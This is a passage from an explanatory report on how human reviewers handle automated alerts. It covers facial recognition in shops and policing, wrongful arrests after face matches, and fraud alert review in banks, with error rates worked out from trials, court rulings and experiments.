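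An override at Rite Aid protected only the customer in front of the worker who made it. The Bronx picture is the clearest example. Over 99 per cent of its alerts came from shops in or near Los Angeles, on the other side of the country. Staff recorded an outcome for fewer than 3 per cent of them, and all of those outcomes were "Bad Match", but Rite Aid left the picture in the database. Staff also reported more than 100 bad matches for a picture from Norfolk, Virginia, while other employees barred customers because of the same entry.

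Staff also complained about false alerts based on pictures added by distant shops. In those eight months, over 5,000 alerts went to shops more than 100 miles from the one that had added the picture. Shoplifters do travel, but limiting each list to pictures from nearby shops would have spared workers from judging these alerts. The FTC found that an internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

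### Two trained staff in New Zealand

Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket company, designed its trial with many of these problems in mind. Between 8 February and 7 September 2024, 25 of its shops used facial recognition to look for people who had previously been violent, abusive or otherwise seriously harmful. Each shop had its own watchlist and could not share it with the others. Two trained staff had to agree on a match before anyone acted on it.

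According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025), the cameras made 225,972,004 face scans, many of them repeat scans of the same people. The software raised 1,742 alerts, about one for every 130,000 scans, and staff confirmed 1,208 of the alerts. A shop received an alert about once every three days, so staff had more time for each one than staff at Rite Aid did.

Some of the 534 alerts without a confirmation may have been correct. Staff may have rejected the match, but they may also have failed to find the person, lacked a second trained colleague, or left the record incomplete. Confirmed matches may also be wrong, because people make mistakes in this kind of judgment in laboratory tests. The software's precision was therefore probably near 70 per cent, but nobody can give an exact figure.

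Staff approached someone in response to about half of the alerts, or about 870 times, according to *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* (2024), Foodstuffs North Island's account of an evaluation by the analytics firm Scarlatti. Even if staff approached only people whose match they had confirmed, they made no approach after well over 300 confirmed matches. They approached the wrong person nine times and asked two of those people to leave.

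The error rate depends on whether the nine errors are divided by the number of alerts or the number of people staff approached. In September 2024, before the evaluation, Scoop published a company statement that the trial had "successfully identified" over 1,747 offenders, which counts every alert as correct. After the evaluation, the company reported a success rate of over 98 per cent. Consumer NZ objected in *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial* that the errors should be divided by the number of people approached, not the number of alerts, because nobody found out whether the other alerts were right. Using an early count of five errors, it calculated a rate of 1 in 175. With the final count of nine, the rate is about 1 in 97.

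That is the better way to count, and 1 in 97 is still better than any result in the face-matching experiments. Shop staff have more information than two photographs, and some would have recognised a repeat offender anyway. But the nine mistakes are only those that came to light, so the figure excludes anyone who left when asked and never complained.

The Commissioner's full report contains more doubtful cases, which Mary Sagen, a critic of the trial, collected for the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties in *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*. According to the passages she quotes, in up to 13 cases staff approached someone without the required two checks or later found they had the wrong person. The notes on another 70 alerts did not make clear whether the person was a match or whether staff had approached them. In 31 cases staff had approached someone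 but had not recorded whether the match was right, and three more records were unclear on both the match and the approach.

Sagen adds these up to 117 potential failures. As a count of mistakes, that is too high, because an incomplete note is not a wrongful accusation, but it gives a rough upper limit. If all 117 were wrongful approaches, which is very unlikely, staff would have been wrong in about 13 per cent of approaches instead of 1 per cent. The most worrying cases are the 31 in which staff approached someone and recorded nothing about the match, since the two-person rule was meant to settle whether the match was correct before staff approached anyone.

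In some of these failures, the second check did not happen. The handheld devices that staff carried also showed extreme close-ups of faces, with no hair or clothing, according to interest.co.nz's *Facial recognition technology trial reduced violence in supermarkets*. A guard looking for someone in a busy aisle needs details such as a red jacket. Without them, staff may approach the wrong person even after correctly verifying a match. The Commissioner recommended larger images and an immediate warning to staff when they skip a step.

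Sagen cites the Commissioner's finding that Foodstuffs had failed to check its watchlist for low-quality images before the trial, and that this contributed to one serious misidentification. In the best-known mistake, staff at a Rotorua supermarket took a Māori mother for a thief they had banned. IAPP reports that this happened on her birthday, in front of her two teenage children. She took her case to New Zealand's Human Rights Review Tribunal in December 2024, according to RNZ's *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified* (2025).

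Scarlatti attributed all nine errors to the human process. But in the cases where the software had matched the wrong face, the staff's only error was failing to catch the mismatch.

Foodstuffs responded by giving staff more training and revising how they verified alerts. It also raised the threshold from 90 to 92.5 per cent during the trial, after false matches had harmed two people, according to MinterEllisonRuddWatts' *Privacy Commissioner releases findings on facial recognition technology trial* (2025). By August 2026 the setting was 93 per cent, according to Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026). The company calls this an "accuracy level", but it is a threshold, like the London police's 0.64, not the share of alerts that are correct.

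The 2026 rules address most of what went wrong at Rite Aid. Two staff members must check a person's conduct and picture before adding them to the list. Entries expire after at most two years, or three months for someone who only helped an offender. Shops review their lists every quarter and can remove an entry that has produced too many false alerts. Under these rules, the Bronx picture would have lasted at most one quarter, and it could not have raised an alert in Los Angeles because shops cannot see each other's lists.

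### Whether the shops became safer

Facial recognition could produce a few wrongful approaches and still be worth having if it prevents enough assaults. Scarlatti estimated that serious harmful behaviour in the trial shops was 16 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been, or about 100 fewer incidents. It attributed about half of that reduction to staff approaching known offenders before they did anything and the rest to offenders staying away.

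The weak point is the planned comparison between the 25 shops and a similar number that did not use the technology. Sagen, drawing on the Commissioner's report, describes how the comparison shops lost interest over the months and reported less reliably, so the evaluators had to rely more on how results changed over time. Foodstuffs had not assigned shops to the two groups at random. If the comparison shops recorded fewer of their incidents, they would look safer than they were, and the technology would look less effective. If the trial shops differed in some other way, such as having managers who were unusually keen on security, the bias could run in the opposite direction. Scarlatti also worked for Foodstuffs, though the Commissioner looked at the data separately and accepted that the technology had made a clear difference.

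The Commissioner pointed in particular to a fall in physical violence, from 12 of 85 incidents in the first half of the trial to one of 48 in the second. This is encouraging but weaker evidence than it looks, because the numbers are small and the cameras were running in both halves. Anything else that changed in the middle of 2024 could have contributed.

Foodstuffs has since estimated that 369 serious incidents were avoided between the start of the trial and the beginning of July 2026. It also reports that serious harmful behaviour fell by 13 per cent, shoplifting by 23 per cent and breaches of a ban by 31 per cent. The fall in serious harmful behaviour is slightly smaller than the trial's 16 per cent, which would fit a fading deterrent effect, but the estimates are too rough to read much into the difference. The large fall in breaches makes sense because the system's most direct function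 is to spot people who are banned from the shop.

More protection probably came with more mistakes. Sagen quotes the evaluator's best judgment from the inquiry report, which was that facial recognition makes staff more likely to wrongly approach someone because they approach more people. Each alert gives them a reason to approach someone they would otherwise have left alone. A guard who works from memory may be wrong in a larger share of his challenges, but he challenges fewer people.

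### Correct matches and wrong accusations in Britain

British shops have made several widely reported mistakes with Facewatch, a facial recognition system used by Sainsbury's and several other chains. The reports are individual accounts, mostly from the customers themselves, and there is no count of how often staff approach customers after an alert, so the error rate is unknown. But the accounts show where things go wrong, and the fault was often in something other than the face matching.

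The alert that led Sainsbury's staff to eject Warren Rajah was about someone else. SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026) describes three employees approaching him. One looked back and forth between her phone and his face, then nodded to the others. She did check, but she may have been judging whether Rajah looked like the person on her screen when somebody who looked more like the picture was elsewhere in the shop. To find out whether he was on the watchlist, Rajah had to send Facewatch his passport and a photograph. Sainsbury's offered him a £75 voucher.

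On 29 April 2025, staff at a B&M shop in Cardiff told Byron Long, who was 66, that he was barred because he had stolen £75 worth of goods on an earlier visit. He had bought only a £7 packet of cat treats on that visit, and security footage confirmed that he had paid for it. The software appears to have recognised the right man, but the shop should never have listed him. A worker who compared the two photographs carefully would only have become more certain of the match. Long refused a £25 voucher, and the campaign group Big Brother Watch complained to Britain's data protection regulator on his behalf.

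| What went wrong | Example | Could a careful look at the two photographs have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| The shop listed an innocent customer | Byron Long at B&M | No, because both show the same person |
| The software matched the customer to somebody else | The Black woman at Rite Aid | Yes, if the faces differ enough |
| Staff approached someone other than the person in the alert | Warren Rajah at Sainsbury's | No, because the match was correct |

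To catch a wrong listing, staff need to see the evidence behind it, or at least be willing to look again when the customer protests. They also need a full-length picture and the place and time of the alert to avoid approaching the wrong person. Most debate about the human check concerns only the middle row.

Customers who are wrongly accused usually cannot tell whether the software matched them to a thief or someone attached the wrong picture to a theft. TechRadar's *'Shaking from head to toe'*, published in October 2026, describes a woman who was told to leave a Budgens shop by staff who said she had stolen "loads of meat" the week before. She and her husband had not been there for months, and either error could explain the accusation. A man wrongly accused by Home Bargains staff said he was afraid to go into shops afterwards.

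Companies can give conflicting explanations of the same incident. In August 2026, two employees at the Sainsbury's in East Dulwich, in south-east London, refused to serve the comedian Matt Arnold and asked him to leave because of an alleged earlier theft. The shop said that an employee had mishandled a correct Facewatch alert, according to Sostav.ru's *Британский магазин приостановил ИИ-распознавание лиц после обвинения покупателя в краже* (2026). But Monitor's *Samodejno prepoznavanje obrazov kupca v veleblagovnici po krivem obtožilo tatvine* (2026) reports that managers apologised to Arnold the next day and told him that the system had misidentified him. Arnold had seen his own face on a screen with a large red circle beside it as he left, which fits the managers' explanation better.

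Sainsbury's suspended the system at that shop. IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's AI Facial Recognition Flags Innocent Shopper as Shoplifter* (2026) contrasts the case with a claim that the technology is 99.98 per cent accurate. That figure could be the share of alerts that are correct or the share of all visitors the software classifies correctly. If the software wrongly flags 0.02 per cent of visitors, a shop with 10,000 visitors a week would get an average of two false alerts a week, which staff would have to catch.

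Sainsbury's continued to expand its use of facial recognition after the Arnold case, according to Neerman's *Sainsbury's sticks with facial recognition despite "false shoplifter" controversy* (2026). The chain had Facewatch in 55 shops by July 2026 and intended to add up to 150 more before Christmas, according to Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury's ramps up facial recognition rollout to tackle shoplifting* (2026). In early December another London customer, aged 58, told news outlets that Sainsbury's had banned her for life after the system mistook her for a shoplifter, as summarised in Crow's Nest's *Sainsbury's banned a 58-year-old customer…* (2026).

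Sainsbury's main evidence that the system works is that 90 per cent of the people it identifies do not come back (SC Media, *Sainsbury's expands facial recognition use to combat shoplifting*, 2026). It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the system without knowing how many shoplifters return to shops that lack the cameras. The figure also doesn't separate thieves who have given up from innocent customers who were too humiliated to return, so a wrongful ban that nobody contests would count as a success.

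## Police officers and face matches

A police officer who acts on a wrong match can do more harm than a shop guard, because officers can detain, search and arrest people. How long the officer has to check the match depends on the kind of search. Live recognition raises an alert as someone walks past a camera, and officers have seconds to decide whether to stop them. Retrospective search starts with a picture of an unknown suspect, often a still from a security camera, and gives an investigator a list of similar faces from police or driving-licence records. The investigator can spend days finding out where those people were at the time of the crime. Yet the longest known wrongful detentions followed retrospective searches in which investigators had time to check the match but didn't.

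### Six trials in London

*Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) is the closest look at how officers handle live alerts. Fussey and Murray followed the last six of the force's ten trials, in Stratford, Soho and Romford, between June 2018 and February 2019. Officers in a control room, usually a van, compared the two photographs in each alert. If they found the match credible, they radioed a description to colleagues on the street, who stopped the person and checked their identity.

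The system produced 42 alerts that the researchers could analyse. Officers rejected 16 and tried to stop someone in the other 26 cases, but lost four people in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, eight were the person the system had identified and 14 were not. Officers had judged these matches good enough to justify a stop, and they were wrong nearly two times in three.

The officers' review still helped a little. If all 16 rejected alerts were false, and we leave out the four people who got away, the software was right in 8 of 38 cases, or 21 per cent, and the review raised this to 36 per cent. The officers caught 16 of 30 false alerts, fewer than the 70 per cent that the imaginary worker in the earlier calculations rejects. These figures show the review in its most favourable light, since some of the rejected alerts may have been correct.

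Fussey and Murray describe a "presumption to intervene". Every briefing told officers that an alert did not prove anyone's identity, but the way they worked made a stop the likely result. Nobody rejected an alert until midway through the third trial the researchers observed. In Romford, when officers in the van disagreed about a match, it became the practice to stop the person. Sometimes officers in the van radioed a description to colleagues while still comparing the pictures, to give them a chance to find the person. Each time, the colleagues tried to stop someone, even when the officers in the van then decided that the match was not credible.

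At the last trial, officers on the street carried phones that received the alerts directly, along with candidate matches that had scored too low to trigger an alert in the van. The force meant the phones as a second check on the van's decisions. But officers with phones never rejected a match that the van had accepted, and they often went after people whose matches the van had rejected or was still considering. They made the decisive choice at least five times and were right twice. In effect, either group could start a stop without the other's agreement, an arrangement that gives lower precision than a single checker, as the earlier calculations showed.

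One of the three mistakes involved a 14-year-old boy in school uniform. Five plain-clothes officers surrounded him and led him by the wrists into a side street before the team in the van had finished reviewing the match and rejected it. Senior officers later acknowledged the problem, but more than one said police culture made it difficult for senior ranks to tell uniformed officers how to behave on the street.

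Officers standing close to the camera had only a few seconds before the person walked past them, while those further away had more time but were more likely to lose the person. In Soho the radio and tablets failed, so an officer reviewing an alert left the van and ran after the man himself. It was the wrong man, and a later look at the photographs showed important differences. On the coldest day of the winter, officers in the van had to describe one woman as wearing a black coat with a fur hood.

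Haste could also lead officers to the right person. The next day in Soho, one officer was concluding that a match was wrong because the two faces differed in age, but a colleague had already left to make the stop. The colleague stopped the right person, the only confirmed match of the day. Fussey and Murray point out that acting with the same haste on the day's other alerts, none of which officers confirmed, would have gone badly. Still, the case shows that officers who review a match more carefully can reject a correct one.

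A higher threshold might have helped more than either. The software raised an alert at a similarity score of 0.55 or higher, and Fussey and Murray list the scores for the Soho and Romford trials, which included all eight correct matches. At 0.6, six of the eight would have remained, along with one mistaken stop and two alerts that officers rejected. At 0.64, the force's later setting, only three alerts would have remained, all correct. The numbers are small, and scores from the trial software may not be comparable with today's, but they show the same trade-off as the worked example.

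South Wales Police ran the other large British trial. The force reported that 2,297 of the 2,470 alerts at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff were false. Its officers also had trouble picking people out of a crowd, in their case rugby fans in identical red jerseys.

### Believers and sceptics

Fussey, Bethan Davies and Martin Innes compared the London and South Wales trials in a 2021 article in the *British Journal of Criminology*. *Policing faces* (Urquhart and Miranda, 2021) reports that the article found London trial staff trusted the software highly despite knowing its limitations, and thought the main challenge was to prove its worth to outsiders. The article also found that teams were sometimes too short-staffed to respond to a match, so some alerts went unanswered for reasons unrelated to trust.

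Fussey and Murray heard an officer tell a briefing that the technology was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system". The people who operated it held more nuanced views. As the trials went on, the overconfidence faded and officers rejected matches more often. They may have learned from their mistakes, since they could find out within minutes, through an identity check, whether a match was correct. Passport staff, who did not improve with experience, may seldom have had such quick feedback.

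In 2018 and 2019, Urquhart and Miranda interviewed 26 frontline officers from two unnamed British forces, and most were sceptical of facial recognition. One sergeant had seen it work a couple of times and called it "pretty terrible". Others thought it too expensive, or unnecessary in places where officers already knew most of the local offenders. Several saw no need for it because they had mobile fingerprint scanners, which one officer said could show that a man calling himself John Smith was really John's brother.

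These officers were mostly judging a tool they did not use, so the interviews are weak evidence of how they would respond to an alert. Sceptical officers also don't necessarily override a match. The officers who stopped Shaun Thompson doubted the match but carried on, asking for his fingerprints, the check that the interviewees preferred. Fingerprints give the police a quick and reliable way to correct a false match, but for an innocent person that check can be more intrusive than the original stop.

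During the Romford trials, some officers also stopped people without any alert, for covering their faces or avoiding the cameras. One man who argued with them received a fixed penalty, and the first trial ended early because so many officers were busy arresting people who had refused to walk past the cameras. An officer could see avoidance as suspicious, although the force had presented the trial as something the public could avoid.

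### What counts as a false alert

The Metropolitan Police now report far better results. Live facial recognition led to 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025, according to *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), the force's announcement of its annual report. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the system scanned more than three million faces and raised ten false alerts, a rate the force puts at 0.0003 per cent.

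That rate is a share of faces, not of alerts, but the share of alerts that were correct must also have been high. If each of the 962 arrests followed a correct alert, at least 99 per cent of alerts with a known outcome were correct. Court evidence supports this. Holgate and Farbey record that 2.1 per cent of alerts were false between January and 10 September 2024, and that none of the 453 alerts in the rest of that year was false. The force had raised its threshold in July.

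Between 1 January and 10 October 2025 there were 12 false alerts, and in four of them the police had no contact with the person. If that was because officers dismissed the matches on screen, they caught a third of the false alerts before approaching anyone, compared with about half in the 2019 report. Twelve cases are too few to establish a trend, but a drop would fit the earlier point that a stricter threshold leaves false alerts that are harder to catch.

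Judging by these four cases, the police count some alerts as false even when nobody checked the person's identity. That is reasonable if one photograph shows a man and the other a woman, but when the faces look more alike, an officer who dismisses an alert cannot be sure that it was wrong. The force can also list an alert as neither true nor false, as it did with one at Wood Green in March 2026.

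The 42 alerts from the 2019 trials can produce three different error rates, depending on how matches are counted. Fussey and Murray called a match verified only after an identity check.

| Alerts counted as false | False | Total counted | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that an identity check proved wrong | 14 | 22 | 64% |
| Those, plus the ones officers rejected | 30 | 38 | 79% |
| Every alert that nobody proved correct | 34 | 42 | 81% |

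Suppose the hesitant officer in Soho had been alone in the van and had rejected the correct match. The first method, which leaves out dismissed alerts, would not count it. The second would count it as a software error, although the officer made the mistake. A force that uses the first method will look more accurate the more alerts its officers dismiss.

The court's figures include two different false-match rates, and the way the force counted may be part of the reason. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the force's software on footage from real deployments. At a threshold of 0.6 and with 10,000 people on the watchlist, it found about one false match for every 6,000 faces. The force counted one for every 33,435 faces on the street from January to 10 September 2024, though the threshold was 0.6 for most of that time. Its watchlists averaged about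 15,500 people in the following months, and longer lists should produce more false alerts. Better lighting, repeated scans of the same people, or alerts that officers dismissed without recording them as false could explain some of the difference. The court did not discuss the difference in its judgment.

Eight of the ten people in the annual report's false alerts were Black. The force said that the sample was very small and that no demographic imbalance was statistically significant. The lack of significance is surprising on a simple calculation. If half of the people passing the cameras had been Black, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten only 5 to 6 per cent of the time, and less often if the share were smaller. The force may have used a different comparison, and the result also depends on who is on the watchlist, since a false alert occurs when someone resembles a person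 on it. The laboratory's tests had found no significant differences by race.

The force also stresses that none of the false alerts led to an arrest. That is a weak standard, because Thompson's stop, which did not end in an arrest, would meet it. During the first Soho trial, a false match did end in an arrest, after a fingerprint check showed that police wanted the person for an offence that would not have put them on the watchlist.

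A correct alert can also lead to little or nothing. In Romford, one man was correctly matched to a watchlist, but the list was out of date and his case was already over. Big Brother Watch complains in *The Met Police's use of live facial recognition branded "chilling" by campaigners* that most of the people flagged in the annual report were not wanted for arrest. This means that the police question many people they have no reason to arrest, although the alerts can still be correct because watchlists also include people under court orders.

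Results also vary greatly from place to place. Police made 173 arrests during a six-month pilot in Croydon, where more than 470,000 people passed fixed cameras, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that British Transport Police scanned over 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology.

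### What the court left open

The hearing in Thompson's case concerned only the replacement policy of September 2024, so the ruling did not decide whether the police were entitled to treat him as they did. His original claim concerned his own stop, under the policy in force at the time, but the two sides agreed to settle that part in December 2024, and the police paid him an amount not given in the judgment. His fellow claimant was Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, who had seen officers stop him.

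The claimants argued that London's new policy gave officers too much freedom to decide where to put facial recognition cameras and whom to look for. A similar argument had succeeded in 2020, when the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police's rules did not properly define who could go on a watchlist or where the force could use the technology. In April 2026, the judges Holgate and Farbey held that London's policy did set clear enough limits. It restricts cameras to crime hotspots, certain security operations and places where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be, and it requires senior approval.

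According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate (that it intruded more than its benefits justified), and they made no claim under the public sector equality duty. The judges said it was not their job to decide whether the technology was a good idea. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered.

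The judgment quotes the policy's rule that an alert alone does not justify an arrest. But under another passage it quotes, officers may arrest or detain a person who does not cooperate if they honestly believe they must do so before they can make further checks. They may then check as soon as they reasonably can. This could apply to a wrongly matched person who refuses to answer questions. The court did not have to decide how far officers could go in a case like Thompson's, so that question remains open.

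After the ruling, the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* said the judgment confirmed that the force was using the technology "responsibly and with care". But the judges had ruled on the written policy and declined to consider complaints about how officers applied it. Thompson planned to appeal, according to *Scotland Yard can keep using live facial recognition on people in London*. The policy may have changed since the hearing, because the force was reviewing it and expected to publish a new version by March 2026.

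### When investigators have time to check

A retrospective match is supposed to be a lead, which an investigator then confirms or rules out with other evidence. Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit in January 2020 shows how that can fail. Someone had stolen watches from a shop, and software matched a still from the security video to Williams's old driving-licence photograph. Police then showed a set of photographs to a security contractor who had seen the video but not the theft itself, and she picked Williams. Police arrested him at home in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours.

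The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so anyone else who compared him with the video was likely to see the same resemblance. The contractor's choice therefore added little, as a second checker does when both checkers find the same faces hard, although it looked like independent confirmation. Even a real eyewitness has this problem, because the suspect is the only person in the line-up whom software picked as a lookalike. A court may still believe such a second opinion.

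Detroit police made a similar mistake in February 2023, when they arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a face search and a photographic line-up. She was eight months pregnant, and police had no report that the suspect was pregnant. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, the city agreed that police would not arrest anyone solely because of a face match or a line-up that directly followed one. They now need independent evidence linking the person to the crime.

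The people who are supposed to check the police may also not know that a face match was used. In 2022, police in Georgia arrested Randal Reid over thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. The detective's warrant application attributed the identification to a "credible source" and did not mention facial recognition, so the judge who signed the warrant could not ask how good the match was. Reid spent almost a week in jail.

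*Arrested by AI*, a Washington Post investigation published in January 2025, suggests that these were not isolated lapses. The reporters examined records from 23 American police departments and found that 15 had arrested people after a face match without independent evidence linking them to the crime. Most of those arrests broke the departments' own rules. In one report, police called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". The reporters also reviewed eight known wrongful arrests and concluded that police could probably have ruled out most of those people with basic work, such as checking an alibi or comparing tattoos.

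Cases that came to light in 2026 follow the same pattern. Angela Lipps, of Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail over bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, after police there used facial recognition. Bank records that existed before her arrest showed she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, but it was her lawyer who obtained them.

In Britain, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, over a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he said he had never visited. He thought the man in the footage looked obviously younger. Thames Valley Police said officers had made their own visual assessment after the software found the match. If so, they checked the match by repeating the comparison the software had already made. Checking for an alibi would have been a better test because it does not depend on appearance.

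Police sometimes reject evidence that is better than the match. In September 2023, the facial recognition system at a casino in Reno, Nevada, matched a customer, Jason Killinger, to a man the casino had banned. Killinger showed the police officer his driving licence, which had a different name on it. The officers in Thompson's case let him go when they saw his passport photograph, but the Reno officer trusted the match more than the licence and suspected that the licence was fake. Killinger spent hours in custody before his fingerprints proved who he was.

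The Reno officer showed automation bias in the strict sense, but the cases where nobody checked an alibi are harder to classify. Those investigators may have trusted the software too much, or they may have been willing to stop looking once they had a plausible suspect, as detectives also do after a mistaken eyewitness identification.

This evidence cannot show how often a face match leads to a wrongful arrest. Calculating a rate requires knowing how many searches led to an arrest and how many of those arrests were wrong, and most police forces publish neither figure. The known cases mostly come from lawsuits and journalists, so they over-represent people who could prove where they were and found a lawyer. Someone with no alibi may have pleaded guilty, and someone whose charges were dropped may never have learned that software was involved. The Post could only study departments that kept detailed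 records and released them. The cases are still useful for finding out which checks failed.

### Face searches on an officer's phone

A newer tool lets officers photograph someone in front of them and immediately search for a match. In November 2026, Privacy International (2026) drew attention to a six-month Metropolitan Police trial that gives 100 officers facial recognition on their mobile devices. The officer decides whose face to search and sees the result while the person is standing there. Unless the force requires a colleague to confirm the match, the officer also decides whether to believe it.

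Some officers interviewed by Urquhart and Miranda had already worried about this kind of use. One sergeant, discussing body cameras that could recognise faces, said police did not need to know everyone's identity because most people they dealt with were law-abiding. Another officer thought it would be very handy to know that someone was wanted without asking for their details, but did not think it morally right to scan everyone.

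American immigration officers have used a face-matching app called Mobile Fortify since 2025. It compares a photograph with around 200 million images in government collections and returns a name and other details, which may include immigration status. Because it searches so many faces, it is likely to find a close lookalike for someone whose own picture is missing. Officers should therefore give a lot of weight to a person's documents, especially when they contradict the app.

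Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, told the news site 404 Media in 2025 that immigration officials had described an apparent match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He said officers could ignore evidence of American citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app said that the person was not a citizen. This is a politician's account of what officials told the committee, and it does not show how often officers have ignored documents. If the account is accurate, an immigration officer who made the same mistake as the Reno officer would be following the guidance.

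404 Media later reported that officers scanned one detained woman's face twice and that the app returned two different names. At least one name was wrong, and an officer who scanned her only once would have had no sign of a problem.

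## Fraud flags in banks and benefit offices

Fraud reviewers rarely meet the people they judge. They work through a queue of flagged payments, accounts or benefit claims, often with only minutes for each, and in many systems they get no reason for the flag. A single document seldom proves that a payment is legitimate, whereas a police officer can settle a doubtful face match by checking a passport. Reviewers have to decide how much checking is enough, and some mistakes have much worse consequences for them than others.

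### From alert to report in a bank

Banks screen for payment fraud and money laundering. Payment-fraud systems score a transfer or card purchase before it goes through, so the reviewer has to decide quickly whether to release it. Money-laundering systems search weeks of past activity for patterns such as repeated cash deposits just below the amount that a bank must report. Some alerts, like the one for these deposits, come from fixed rules, and others come from models trained on past cases.

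A first reviewer compares the flagged activity with what the bank knows about the customer, such as their job and usual payments, and either closes the alert or escalates it to an investigator. The investigator gathers more records and may recommend a suspicious activity report, which the bank sends to a national financial-crime agency. Staff may ask the customer about a payment, but they must not reveal that they have filed a report, so they can't discuss their suspicion openly.

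The best public figures on alert volume are old and come from a survey of 19 banks that the Bank Policy Institute, an American trade group, published in 2018. In the previous year, the banks had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports. If each report came from one alert, staff closed 96 per cent of alerts without a report. Some of those alerts may have been correct, since nobody investigated most of them further. A report doesn't prove a crime either. Among the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up a median of 4 per cent of reports, so reviewers seldom learn whether they were right.

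Banks publish even less about review times. The 19 banks employed about 14,000 people on this work, which comes to about five alerts per person per working day. Many of those people had other duties, so the average alert must have taken well under an hour and a half.

Escalating an alert is safer for the reviewer than closing it. If the customer is innocent, the reviewer who escalated has only been careful. But a reviewer who closes an alert usually has to write down why, and a regulator may read that note years later, after the customer has been charged with a crime. In Britain, bank staff who fail to report when they have reasonable grounds for suspicion can face up to five years in prison. American law protects banks from lawsuits over the reports they file. In October 2025, American regulators said no rule requires a bank to document a decision not to report, and that a short note would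 usually be enough. This guidance will help reviewers only if banks also relax their own procedures.

When alerts arrive faster than staff can review them, a bank can hire more people, let the queue grow or raise fewer alerts. HSBC's American bank had a backlog of more than 17,000 unreviewed alerts in 2010. Federal prosecutors, who announced a settlement with U.S. Bank in 2018, said it had capped the number of alerts to suit its staffing. The bank also tested transactions just below the cut-off, and stopped after 30 to 80 per cent of those its employees reviewed led to a report, compared with 4 per cent of ordinary alerts in the survey.

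### Three analysts and a fraud score

Two experiments with the same three professional analysts tested whether a fraud score, or an explanation of it, helps people review payments. The analysts checked past purchases from a large online retailer. The retailer's software automatically approved about 82 per cent of purchases and declined about 3 per cent, so people mostly saw cases where the model's score was inconclusive.

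Jesus, Bento and colleagues (*How can I choose an explainer?*, 2021) first gave the analysts only the transaction details, then added the model's score, and finally added an explanation. Three widely used methods produced the explanations, each by listing the six details that raised or lowered the score most. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, 2022) repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions and got a different result.

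| What the analysts saw | Jesus and colleagues: accuracy, time | Amarasinghe and colleagues: accuracy, time, share escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction details only | 62%, 60 seconds | 77%, 79 seconds, 5.9% |
| Details and score | 51%, 45 seconds | 82%, 51 seconds, 2.2% |
| Details, score and a real explanation | 57–60%, 43–50 seconds | 81–83%, 58–67 seconds, 2.6–3.2% |
| Details, score and a random or irrelevant explanation | Not tested | 81–83%, 56–62 seconds, 1.2–1.6% |

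The score made the analysts less accurate in the first experiment and more accurate in the second. One likely reason is that Jesus and colleagues used a sample in which half of the purchases were fraudulent, whereas the real share among reviewed purchases was 15 per cent. Analysts who expect fraud to be rare will approve too many purchases when it is common. Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the real share, used more transactions, and let analysts escalate a case to a senior colleague, as they can at work.

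Accuracy is a poor measure of the analysts' performance, because an analyst who approved every purchase would have been right 85 per cent of the time and caught no fraud. Amarasinghe and colleagues also estimated the share of possible revenue that mistakes would cost the retailer. They assumed that a missed fraud cost three times the purchase price and a blocked honest purchase 0.8 times the price. The analysts lost 9.5 per cent of possible revenue without the score and 8.9 per cent with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Approving everything would have lost about 13 per cent if fraudulent and honest purchases were of similar value.

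The analysts caught about half of the frauds with or without the score, but with it they declined 12 per cent of honest purchases instead of 19. They also spent 28 seconds less per purchase, mainly because they escalated fewer cases. The researchers added ten minutes for each escalated case, so fewer escalations account for about 22 of the 28 seconds.

Explanations slowed the analysts down without improving their decisions. Lists of details picked at random did about as well as the real ones, even though the analysts could tell they were worse and rated them lower. With real explanations, the analysts were sure of their answer on 27 to 36 per cent of purchases, up from 24 per cent with the score alone. An employer who judged the explanations by asking staff whether they helped would probably have kept them.

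The experiment had only three analysts, and they all went through the stages in the same order, so practice could explain part of the improvement after the score appeared. The researchers suspect that the analysts also learned to ignore explanations as it went on.

Software already did the first review of most purchases at this retailer, and banks are now giving AI systems the same role for money-laundering and sanctions alerts. The published evidence comes mostly from companies that sell or use these systems. In 2025 the supplier Nasdaq Verafin said its AI analyst cut the work of reviewing sanctions alerts by more than 80 per cent. That figure does not show whether the system closed the right alerts. To find out, a bank would have to have people review a random sample of closed alerts without telling them what the system had decided. U.S. Bank's abandoned tests worked on a similar principle.

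### Michigan's two error rates

The US state of Michigan provides a rare comparison of fraud findings made with and without staff. Its unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. Until August 2015, the system could find that a claimant had committed fraud without anyone reviewing the case. In other cases, it flagged suspected fraud but staff had some part in the decision.

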